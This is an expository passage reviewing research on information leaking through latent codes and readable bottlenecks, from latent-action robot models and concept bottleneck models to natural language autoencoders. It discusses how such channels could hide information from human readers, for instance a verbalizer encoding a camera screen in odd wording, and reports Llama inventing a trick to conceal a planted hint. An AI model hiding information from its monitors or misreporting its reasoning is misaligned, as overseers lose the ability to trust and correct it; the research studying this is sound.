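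The gains on the first five benchmarks are encouraging, especially since Fleuret kept training settings that others had tuned for the standard model. Results from the shorter runs were much less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.6%. An allowance of 1/4 bit gave 29.2%, 1/2 bit gave 45.0%, 1 bit gave 34.6% and 2 bits gave 32.4%. It is unclear why only the half-bit allowance helped, although the gain reappeared in the longer run.

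It is also unclear how much the large models used their codes. Between an allowance of 1/4 bit and one of 2 bits, the prediction loss changed by only about 0.01 nats per token, out of about 2. If the decoder had fully used the additional 1.75 bits, the loss would have fallen by 1.2 nats. The codes may have helped in ways that barely affect the average loss, such as settling the direction of an answer early. But the encoder also reads the user's prompt during use, and its extra layer can attend both forwards and backwards, which might improve the scores by itself. A test with the codes held fixed or shuffled could help separate these explanations, but Fleuret does not report one for the large models. He also leaves the behaviour of larger models to future work.

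At 4 bits per token, the codes clearly mattered, as the training loss and benchmark scores of both sizes of model collapsed. Fleuret concludes that the encoder had found a way to send the decoder the tokens it was supposed to predict. The standard 8-billion-parameter model had a loss of about 2.6 bits per token, so 4 bits were enough to convey the average token in full, but 2 bits were not.

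## Experiments in which latent inputs give away the target

Any design that computes a latent input from the target can fail as Fleuret's models did at 4 bits per token. If the latent input can hold the whole target, the model can copy the target from it and reach zero loss. It would do so for any possible outcome, so it is useless as a forecast.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes training in terms of an energy, a number that should be low for outcomes that fit the input and high for the rest. He gives four criteria for a predictor that works with learned representations instead of raw data. The representations of the input and the target should each keep as much information as possible, the target's representation should be easy to predict from the input's, and the latent variable should carry as little information as possible. Without the last criterion,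 any outcome would have a low energy for some value of the latent variable.

### Codes computed from the prediction error

An earlier design was meant to keep anything the input could already explain out of the code. In *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks*, Henaff, Zhao and LeCun (2017) trained video predictors in two stages. In the first stage, a network predicts the next frames from the recent ones, with its latent input fixed at zero. Where several futures are possible, the best single prediction is their average, so a paddle that might move left or right becomes a blur.

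In the second stage, the training program subtracts the prediction of a frozen copy of this network from the true frames. An encoder compresses the remaining error into a few numbers. The original network then continues training with the recent frames and these numbers as input. The copy stays frozen because, if its predictions changed, the error could include information that the recent frames already explain.

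The constraint is the length of the code. Henaff and colleagues used 2 numbers for the video game Breakout, 32 for simulated driving, and 8 for two other games and for pictures of objects that a robot pokes. A single frame of Breakout has 7,056 pixels. With a longer code, the network could simply undo the encoding and add the error back to its prediction. (A real number can in principle hold any amount of information, so this limit is a practical one.)

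To generate a new future, the program picks a stored code at random from the training examples and combines it with the new input. The blurred paddle then becomes sharp and moves differently depending on the code. Henaff and colleagues also compared the true outcome with the best of several predictions. As the number of predictions grew, their model's best prediction came closer to the true outcome, but that of a generative adversarial network did not, which indicates that the adversarial network was not using its noise input.

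This test detects collapse but not leakage. A model that copied whole frames from its codes would also come closer to the truth with more attempts, because a larger sample of stored frames would include better matches. The pictures are some evidence against such copying, since the poked objects moved only to nearby positions. But Henaff and colleagues did not measure how much information a code contained about the scene it came from.

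Encoding the error does not guarantee that the code is independent of the input, as the vault example shows. There, 1 stands for a diamond and 0 for no diamond. A network trained on squared error predicts 0.9 after a glimpse of the diamond and 0.1 after a glimpse of an empty pedestal.

| Camera showed | Truth | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | diamond | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| diamond | no diamond | 0.9 | −0.9 |
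| no diamond | diamond | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| no diamond | no diamond | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The sign of the error shows whether the diamond is there, and its size shows whether the camera was wrong. A one-bit code could convey either fact, and either code would bring the training loss to zero. The two codes give different results only when the program draws them at random. If the codes record camera errors, 90% of them indicate no error, so the predictions agree with the glimpse 90% of the time, as they should. If the codes record whether the diamond is there, the prediction is again a 50/50 guess.

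Henaff and colleagues acknowledge that drawing codes uniformly ignores any dependence on the input, and suggest learning a distribution of codes for each input. Training on absolute error, as they did for the robot pictures, would avoid the problem in the vault. The first prediction would be what the camera showed, and the error would be zero on nine nights out of ten.

### Actions inferred from pairs of frames

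Henaff and colleagues suggested that such codes might recover actions from unlabelled videos. Latent-action models use this idea. An inverse model produces a code from two successive frames, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is then used in place of an action. A robot's control program can learn to predict the code from the robot's observations, and a small decoder, trained on a few labelled recordings, turns codes into motor commands.

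The inverse model sees the frame that the forward model has to predict, so its code may end up describing that frame, as *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) points out. The usual safeguard is to allow only a limited set of codes. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that do this, including Genie (2024), which Bruce and colleagues trained on video games. In a game, designers know roughly how many actions to expect. Choosing among eight codes, for example, conveys at most 3 bits, far too little to describe a frame.

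Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied what such limited codes describe, using a linear version of these models in which the next frame is

(current frame) + (effect of the action) + (other changes)

If the changes are unrelated to the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. So the code captures the largest changes first, whatever caused them.

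Suppose an action changes one feature of the picture with a variance of 1, while a passer-by changes another with a variance of 4. A code with a single number can describe only one of these changes. The error is 4 if it describes the action and 1 if it describes the passer-by, so training leads it to describe the passer-by. A code with two numbers describes both changes, so no code length captures the action alone.

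Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. When the other changes had half the standard deviation of the action's effects, an eight-dimensional code captured the action and little else. When the other changes had twice the standard deviation of the action's effects, no code length excluded them. Random noise spread evenly over all features did little harm, because it has no dominant direction.

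What the code contains also depends on how people collect the videos. If an expert always responds to the same scene in the same way, the forward model can learn that response and predict its effects from the current frame, so the code describes only the part of the action that the model cannot predict from the scene. In the simulations, the code contained less information about the action when the behaviour was more predictable, so Zhang and colleagues recommend more exploratory recordings. This result follows from the limit on how many bits a latent input can save, because an action that the current frame fully determines saves none.

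### Swapping the robot

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the linear analysis to surroundings that change independently of the action. The forward model can get information about the new surroundings only through the code. They prove that, if the surroundings vary in every direction, every solution with the lowest possible loss has a code that depends on them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* makes the related argument that generative models can get rid of irrelevant details only by pushing them into a latent variable.

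To test this in a trained model, Lee and colleagues used pairs of videos that show the same movement by different robots, with software having replaced the robot in one video of each pair. They gave the inverse model the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the replacement. They then gave the forward model the resulting code and the same current frame. A code that described only the movement would have led the forward model to predict the original robot in its new position.

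LAPA's prediction resembled the replacement robot rather than the original. Its accuracy at predicting the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal use, or roughly five times the squared error. Compared with the frame showing the replacement, the prediction was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model saw the replacement throughout. LAPA uses discrete codes, so a limited set of codes did not prevent the leak.

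*CLAW* (2026) turns this kind of swap into a score by combining the code from each transition with many other scenes. The scale runs from an ideal model, which carries out the action correctly in any scene, to a model whose "code" is the next frame itself, which changes every scene into the one the code came from. A low score is not enough to show that the codes are useful, because a code that carried no information would not leak either.

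Lee and colleagues also built a small artificial world, a four-by-four grid. A square moves through the top three rows along a fixed path, and the four cells of the bottom row switch on or off at random at every step. Since the path is fixed, the current frame determines the action. All 4 bits of uncertainty about the next frame come from the bottom row, so a code can reduce the loss only by describing the noise. As they made the bottom row brighter, the code learned by standard training captured more of its noise.

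Two changes to the training objective prevented this at every brightness. The first used pairs of recordings of the same movement with different noise. The forward model had to predict the next frame of one recording using a code from the other, so only information common to both recordings was useful. The second trained the code to predict the true action. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, predicting any target that does not depend on the surroundings makes the codes more consistent across surroundings. Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of an image moves, might serve as such a target when the actions have no labels.

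### A tighter bottleneck or a few labels

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, compared these remedies on four simulated robot tasks in which videos played in the background, the camera shook, and the robot changed colour. They started from LAPO, an earlier latent-action model with discrete codes, and measured how well a linear function of the code predicted the true action.

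Removing the limit to discrete codes greatly improved the predictions on clean videos but made almost no difference with distractions. Increasing the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers then made the predictions 2.5 times better by this measure. The larger code and three other changes, such as comparing frames several steps apart, together improved them eightfold. Nikulin and colleagues reason that the inverse model can't separate actions from distractions, so a large code at least includes the action along with everything else.

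Robots trained on the wider codes still performed poorly. Their scores were up to twice those of robots trained with LAPO, but only slightly better than those of robots that imitated the few labelled recordings. The linear test shows whether the code contains the action, but not how much else it contains, and a control program that learns to predict the code has to predict all of it.

Labels helped much more. Every method already trained its final decoder on the true actions from up to 128 of the 5,000 recordings of each task, about 2.5%. Nikulin and colleagues used these labels to train the codes too. The resulting robots averaged 44% of the score of robots trained on labels for every recording. Labels also made short codes workable. Reducing the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered the score by 16% when the codes were trained with labels and by 63% when they were not.

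One limit of these results is that Nikulin and colleagues tuned the latent-action models using the true actions, which developers would normally not have. Another is that when they trained the codes on videos of other robots, the labels helped, but the final scores were no better than those from imitating the labelled recordings alone. They also saw no sign that the inverse model was copying the next frame and suggested that copying is unlikely with detailed images. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly with their swap and found the opposite, though in a different model.

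In the linear simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labels for 1% of the data were enough to recover the action despite strong disturbances. Their proof assumes that the disturbances and the action affect different features. *Segment to Focus* (2026) objects that latent-action models were designed to avoid relying on labels, and looks for a remedy without them.

The type of bottleneck still matters on varied video. Garrido and colleagues trained models on ordinary online videos and compared discrete codes with two kinds of continuous code. One kind had added noise and a penalty on the rate, and the other had a penalty that kept most of its numbers near zero. By changing the penalties, they could make the continuous codes carry almost no information, leave them almost unrestricted, or set them anywhere in between. The discrete codes barely improved on a model without a code. For example, only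 the continuous codes could convey that a man had walked into the scene.

Garrido and colleagues also found that the codes with the lowest prediction error were not always the best for controlling a robot. A penalty can adjust how much information the code carries, but the evidence so far suggests that when other movement dominates the video, training also requires a signal that indicates which changes are actions. Labels are the most direct such signal, and paired recordings can provide another.

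### Weights and latent inputs that trade places

Even a perfect fit does not determine what a code contains. Zhang and colleagues found that in the linear model, the code can include, say, 30% of the current frame without changing the prediction, if the forward model's weights pass on only the other 70%. Training the inverse and forward models on differently altered versions of the frames prevents this split, because the two shares then no longer add up to the right frame.

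Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a similar freedom in networks that represent uncertainty about their weights and also have a latent input. Their example is a patient's response to treatment, which depends on measured quantities such as blood pressure and unmeasured ones such as stress. The latent input represents the unmeasured quantities, and the model treats it as varying randomly between patients and independent of the measurements.

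Suppose the response is 2(x + z), where x is a measurement and z is stress. A patient with x = 3 and z = 0.5 has a response of 7. A model with a weight of 2.5 also gives 7 if it assigns this patient a stress of −0.2. In general, for any number C other than zero, the weight 2/C and the stress values

z′ = (C − 1)x + Cz

reproduce every response exactly. This is another case of non-identifiability, since no amount of data on x and the response can distinguish these versions by their fit.

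In the version with a weight of 2.5, C is 0.8 and every stress value contains −0.2x, so the latent input contains part of the measurement. The larger weight compensates for this, but only for patients whose responses the model has been given. For a new patient, the model draws z from its prior independently of x, so it predicts 2.5(x + z), which is 25% too large.

More data can make this worse. Suppose x has mean zero and variance 4, and z has variance 1. The altered stress values then have a variance of 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8. They lie closer to zero than the true values, so a Gaussian prior gives them a higher log probability, by an average of 0.144 bits per patient, or 144 bits over 1,000 patients. The prior on the weight counts only once, so its effect does not grow with the number of patients. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a wrong combination of weights and latent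 values will almost certainly score higher than the true one for any bounded prior on the weights. Their theorem covers a single unit like this one, under a mild condition on the variances, and networks with one hidden layer.

The problem arises from scoring one set of latent values together with the weights. Averaging over all possible stress values would rule out the weight of 2.5, because that weight gives an average response of 2.5x instead of 2x. But for neural networks, training has to use a bound like D + R instead of the exact average. Yacoby and colleagues tried a dataset in which z switches between two functions, which their Gaussian approximation fits badly. In four of five samples of the data, the solution with the best bound predicted outcomes where the data had none.

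The example suggests that background knowledge is hard to separate from facts about the case at hand. The weight should hold the general rule and the latent values should describe individual patients, but a good fit does not show that training has divided the information this way. Someone who inspected only the weight would infer the wrong rule. Only the assumptions that z is independent of x and follows its prior distinguish the true version from the others.

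Yacoby and colleagues therefore enforce both assumptions. They first fit an ordinary network and set all the latent values to zero on average, which forces the weights to explain as much as possible. They then penalize dependence between x and z, and any difference between the overall distribution of z and its prior. In the vault, this would penalize a code that encodes the diamond, because that code depends on the glimpse, but not one that encodes camera errors.

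To detect leakage, they estimated the mutual information between x and z after training. The table gives their results on five artificial datasets, with loss measured as negative log-likelihood on test data. "Full method" means the special starting point plus penalties whose strengths they chose on separate validation data.

| Dataset | Information, standard | Information, starting point only | Information, full method | Loss, standard | Loss, starting point only | Loss, full method |
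|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Tail | 0.243 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 1.867 | 1.481 | 1.426 |
| Goldberg | 0.229 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 1.026 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Williams | 0.982 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 1.033 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Yuan | 0.240 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 1.278 | 1.211 | 1.211 |
| Depeweg | 0.428 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 2.342 | 1.973 | 1.973 |

The loss fell on all five datasets and the leakage on four. Most of the improvement came from the starting point, and on three datasets the full method gave exactly the same results as the starting point alone. The penalties clearly helped only on Heavy Tail, where the noise is lopsided. So the order of training may matter more than the penalties, which would support Henaff and colleagues' decision to first train without a code.

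On six real datasets, the full method also had a lower loss than standard training, though the difference on one was tiny. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, a network without a latent input had the lowest loss, but its 95% prediction intervals contained only about 80% of the outcomes, compared with about 94% for the full method.

The dependence between x and z is also hard to penalise accurately. Estimating how the codes vary for one input requires data on the different outcomes that could have followed it, but the data usually contain only one. A patient's code should depend on that patient's response, so an estimate based on single responses will show some dependence even when the model is correct.

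## Experiments with human-readable bottlenecks

In the experiments on video and robots, the codes were lists of numbers, and researchers needed swaps, labels or statistical estimates to find out what the codes contained. A code made of named concepts or English sentences should be easier to check. The reporter that Krakovna and colleagues proposed would produce such a code, since its answers are all that the predictor receives. Several groups have trained smaller systems with a readable bottleneck, and some have measured how much information passes through it that a person reading the code would miss.

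### Predicting from named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used one network to map an input to a list of concepts chosen by people and another to predict the target from that list alone. For knee x-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the target was the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the second network used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to predict which of 200 species the bird belonged to. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that entry and see how the predicted severity changes.

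The networks can learn separately, with the true concepts as the second network's input, or one after the other, with the second network learning from the first one's output. They can also learn together, by minimising

(target loss) + λ × (concept loss)

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Training the networks together gave a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 24.3% when the bottleneck networks were trained one after the other and 19.9% when they were trained together. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the final prediction. This helps accuracy, but the concepts may no longer have their intended meanings.

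### What a graded score gives away

A concept network usually outputs a probability, such as 0.9 for "bone spur", and the next network receives that number. In the vault, 0.90 for "the diamond is there" could mean that all is well and 0.91 that a screen is in front of the camera. A person would read both as "yes". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures such leakage as

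I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

where C is the list of yes/no concepts and Ĉ the list of scores. This is the value of a latent input again, with the named concepts as the observed input.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores leak information even when nothing in training rewards it. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no" and a predictor that used only those answers would be right half the time. The concept network finished training before the second network began, so its training did not reward encoding whether a digit was odd. The second network, which predicted odd or even from the concept scores, reached 69% accuracy. A digit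 that looks somewhat like a four gets a higher "is a four" score than one that looks nothing like it, so the score carries a good deal of information about which digit it is.

Meaningless concepts can also carry information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random planes through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table gives the accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, in per cent. A network given the pixels reached 99%.

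| Number of random concepts | Yes/no labels | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The yes/no column contains no leakage as the formula defines it, because the labels are accurate. But it shows that a long list of true answers can describe an input well regardless of what the questions were about. Similarly, a predictor could rebuild a frame of footage from the answers to thousands of questions about light and dark spots.

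Joint training adds an incentive to hide information. In another experiment, the target was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the named concepts covered only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise it depends on the third. The true concepts therefore give 0.5 bits of information about the target out of a possible 1, and the best possible accuracy is 75%, which a network trained on them achieved. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed entry to the list of concepts did not fix this, because the entry did not reliably capture the third number. Removing correlations between the entries in a related design also failed, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

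*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that real concepts seldom determine the target completely. When they don't, there is an incentive to pass additional information about the target through the bottleneck.

### The cost of yes-or-no answers

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, compares graded scores with yes/no concepts on the birds and on hospital records. In the hospital records, 22 concepts such as "severe fever" determine a patient's warning score from 0 to 15. The label network in the yes/no models is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot learn a code. In use, the program draws many possible lists of concepts and averages the predictions. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and a list of concepts counts as correct only if every entry is right.

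| Model | Patients, concepts | Patients, score | Birds, concepts | Birds, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes/no | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes/no, predicted in sequence | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The third row is the clearest evidence of leakage. The model named the right species for 82.1% of the birds but described only about one in a thousand fully correctly. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ for birds and reported an average error of 3.1% per concept, so a low average error does not show that the model bases its prediction on the description.

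The same problem appears when people correct a model's concept scores. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the scores with the true concepts, the yes/no models improved, but the jointly trained models got worse because the replacement erased the extra information encoded in their scores.

Switching to yes/no concepts cost 3.2 percentage points on the birds and 1.4 on the patients, compared with the best graded model. Most or all of that loss came from predicting each concept independently, which can give a bird both of two incompatible wing colours. Predicting the concepts in sequence, each with access to those before it, recovered it, although an epoch of training on the patient records took 173 seconds instead of 27. (The comparison on birds is not quite even, since the yes/no models also had a larger label network.)

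In both datasets, the concepts cover everything the input reveals about the target. When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts, the yes/no models became less accurate than the graded model, so the researchers added a side channel of unnamed yes/no entries to carry the missing information. With the side channel, the yes/no models matched the graded model's accuracy. Designers can average over the side channel to get a prediction based on the named concepts alone, and the gap between the two predictions shows how much the named concepts leave out.

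The side channel had 20 entries for the patients and 100 for the birds, so it could have carried the whole answer and made the named concepts irrelevant. 4 bits are enough to give a warning score, and 7.6 bits are enough to name one of 200 species. In Havasi and colleagues' results, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts, except on birds when people corrected only one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites them for the claim that a side channel sacrifices people's ability to correct the model.

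### Answering from the reasoning alone

A fixed list of concepts requires labels for each of them. Language models can write their own descriptions, and many already write out reasoning before they answer, but they can also ignore it and answer from the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the question. A model reads it and writes a short text, and the same model then has to predict the answer from the text alone. The reward is

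log p(answer | text) − log p₀(answer | text₀)

where p₀ and text₀ come from a frozen copy of the untrained model. For each question the model writes several texts, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to what the frozen copy would produce, to discourage private codes.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and texts of 50 to 150 tokens. The comparison model had the same training but could still see the question when it answered. Scores are percentages.

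| Benchmark | Before training | Text only | Text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |

The scores before training are not very informative, because 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. The last two columns are more informative. Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, with nearly all of the drop on MMLU and GSM8K.

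To test whether the model depends on its text, Viteri and colleagues deleted or garbled part of it. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered the text-only model's accuracy by 25 percentage points more than the comparison model's, and on MMLU by 4.4 points more. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia article, the text-only model's extra loss grew from 0.24 nats with a fifth of its text damaged to 0.98 nats with all of it damaged. Much of this difference follows from the design, because the text-only model has no other input. On addition, damage hurt both models about equally, so even the model that could see the numbers depended on its written steps.

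They also gave Llama's texts on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. As Llama trained, its texts made the right answer more probable for these models too. This is the best of the tests for two reasons. First, training did not change the other models, so their improvement must come from the text, whereas part of Llama's could have come from learning to guess typical answers. Second, GPT-2 is a much weaker model and is unlikely to decipher a code that Llama had invented.

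The transfer test does not rule out a text that simply states the answer, which helps every reader whether or not the steps before it had anything to do with how the model found it. Viteri and colleagues accept this. They claim that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it shows how the model computed it, and they argue that the model usually cannot solve these problems while reading the question. That is plausible for a sum of 15 numbers, but less so for multiple-choice questions, where a model may recognise the answer at once and needs only 2 bits to convey it. They ran the transfer test on GSM8K and Wikipedia, not on the multiple-choice questions.

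### Short lists of concepts from inside a model

Other systems try to describe what a model represents internally instead of what it writes. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents one built at the research organisation Transluce. An encoder takes the activations of a Llama model (the numbers the model computes while processing text) and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives only these concepts. During the main stage of training, Llama processes a passage, the encoder receives its activations on 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. The decoder then learns to answer questions such as what Llama has assumed about a user. The encoder never receives the question or the continuation, so it cannot copy the answer from them as the encoders in earlier sections did.

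Huang and colleagues compared the concept decoder with LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads all the activations. After training on 36 million tokens, the concept decoder did about as well as LatentQA on questions about users' gender and age, which neither had trained on. But the bottleneck reduced accuracy on harder tests. In one, they gave Llama a secret hint containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked, Llama usually made up a clever trick to explain its answer. Decoders often revealed the hint, but the version without the bottleneck did best.

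This test shows that a decoder can find the hint in the activations, but not quite that it can tell whether Llama *used* the hint. The hint was in the user's message, so a decoder that only detected it would give the same answer. An experiment in which Llama read only "Hi." was a better check on guessing. Huang and colleagues added a direction for some concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. Nothing in the message suggests oceans, so a decoder that mentions them must have read the activations. The concept decoder named the right concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself.

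Hidden codes are harder to exclude. Choosing 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token can convey about 196 bits, or more than 3,000 bits over 16 tokens, and the decoder also receives a graded strength for each concept. The continuation the decoder must predict contains only about 42 bits, at the 2.6 bits per token of Fleuret's standard model, so a list short enough to read can still be far too large to limit information.

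As a safeguard, people can compare the decoder's claims with the concepts it received. A separate program writes a description of each concept from the passages that activate it. When Llama refused harmful requests, its answers cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. The same description also included full stops and future events, so the concept may well be active on harmless requests. The evidence is stronger for a mistake in arithmetic. When Llama answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder's output sometimes mentioned dates, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had corrected the same error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

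The descriptions do not always explain what the decoder does with a concept. In one example, Llama had been told indirectly that a user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can infer from these names that the user is male, but a person reading the list would more likely conclude that the conversation was about somebody called Jeff. In the terms used earlier, the information is usable for the decoder but not necessarily for us.

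### Activations put into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with free text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector z into a description v. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward for vectors of standard length as

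−2 (1 − cos(z, reconstructed z))

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for an unrelated vector. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even to make sense. It starts out readable because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, both models first train on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, Anthropic's language model.

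Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with a control in which the model Qwen3-8B estimated the age of a blog's author or the period of a book, from either the text itself or a few descriptions of its activations on that text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of 32 phrasings of the request, so the descriptions conveyed something that it did not state when it read the original.

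But good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Slava Chalnev's independent version of the method, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This takes only 10 bits, which an arbitrary label could supply, and simple linear classifiers still extracted more information from the activations than the descriptions did. The paper also points to cases in which an explanation came from the verbalizer's own processing rather than the model under study.

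The most direct test of whether the reward favours sensible descriptions is discouraging. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) counts a description as implausible if, for example, it says that a baking recipe is about dogs. With reinforcement learning, plausibility rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in autoencoders that began with implausible descriptions, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in those that began with plausible ones. If larger models behave the same way, readability comes from the initial summaries and further training reduces it.

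### When the model knows more than its readers

Unlike predicting footage, reconstructing activations can reward a truthful report of a screen even if the screen never slips. If the predictor's activations represent the screen, a description that omits it will reconstruct them less accurately. The Transluce design lacks this advantage because its main training rewards only what helps predict later text.

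But the incentive may be very small. If the screen accounts for 1% of the squared length of the activation vector, leaving it out of an otherwise perfect description reduces the reward by only 0.01. The reward depends on how much of the vector a fact occupies rather than how much the fact matters to people. The verbalizer can also avoid that loss by encoding the screen in an odd choice of words that only the reconstructor can decode.

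In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the hint, chosen the injected concept or looked up the author's age. The results show that a readable bottleneck can bring out information that a model does not otherwise state, which is useful. They cannot show that a description is accurate when nobody can check it, because a verbalizer that is accurate about facts people know and misleading about the rest would get the same scores.

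Tests of whether another reader can use the text also become harder to interpret. GPT-2 could use Llama's solutions to school mathematics, which was evidence against a hidden code. If a far more capable model wrote about tampering that involved concepts we lack, a weaker reader might fail to use the text because it contained a code or because the subject was too difficult. If the weaker reader did find the text useful, the text might have left out the difficult part.

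## Predicting actions when luck or a hidden cause shaped the data

A predictor can also forecast what a person or a program will do next. If engineers carry out its forecasts, it becomes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The latent input then often describes how each recording ended. Such a policy can go wrong if the ending depended on luck, or if the demonstrator knew something missing from the recordings.

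### Asking for a high return

The best-known design of this kind is the Decision Transformer (2021). It learns to predict each recorded action from the events so far and the return, meaning the total reward still to come in that recording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a user runs it by specifying a high target return. The program then carries out the predicted action, reduces the target by the reward it receives, and repeats. A much smaller network does about as well on most of the standard simulated robot tasks, so the survey attributes the results to the use of returns rather than to the transformer.

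Suppose a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe choice always pays 4. In the recorded data, players chose each option half the time. Only gamblers ever received 10, so a model that predicts which action preceded a return of 10 will always predict "gamble". That prediction is correct, but a policy that always gambles earns only 1 on average. The return reflects both the action and the luck that followed. It carries 1.234 bits of information, of which 1 bit identifies the action and 0.234 bits indicate whether a gamble paid off.

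Asking for a return of 4 would solve the problem, but only because the gamble never pays 4. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which no target works. One action always pays 1. Of two gambles, both of which lose money on average, one also pays 1 about half the time. If recorded players choose all three equally often, a third of the recordings with a return of 1 contain that gamble, which averages −2.5. A policy that imitates those recordings earns

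2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

and more data would not change this figure.

### Separating actions from chance

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned summary z of the future. The summary may describe what the player will do, but not how chance will respond. Training minimises the log loss on the recorded actions, subject to two conditions at every step:

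I(r; z | h, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | h, a) = 0

Here h is the history up to and including the current state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Because the target is the action, z can still lower the loss. In the vault, a similar condition made a latent input useless because the protected variable was also the target.

In the gambling example, the return violates the first condition because, once we know that a player gambled, it provides a further 0.469 bits of information about whether the gamble paid off. A summary that contains only the action satisfies both conditions and predicts the action just as well. When the program is used, it draws many summaries from a learned prior, estimates the average return for each with a second network, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates would be 1 for gambling and 4 for the safe choice.

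Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates equal the policy's actual average returns if the conditions hold exactly, the networks are perfect, and rewards and transitions follow the same probabilities in the data as when the policy is used. The proof works because knowing z does not change the probabilities of chance events, so recordings with a given z look just like those the policy will produce.

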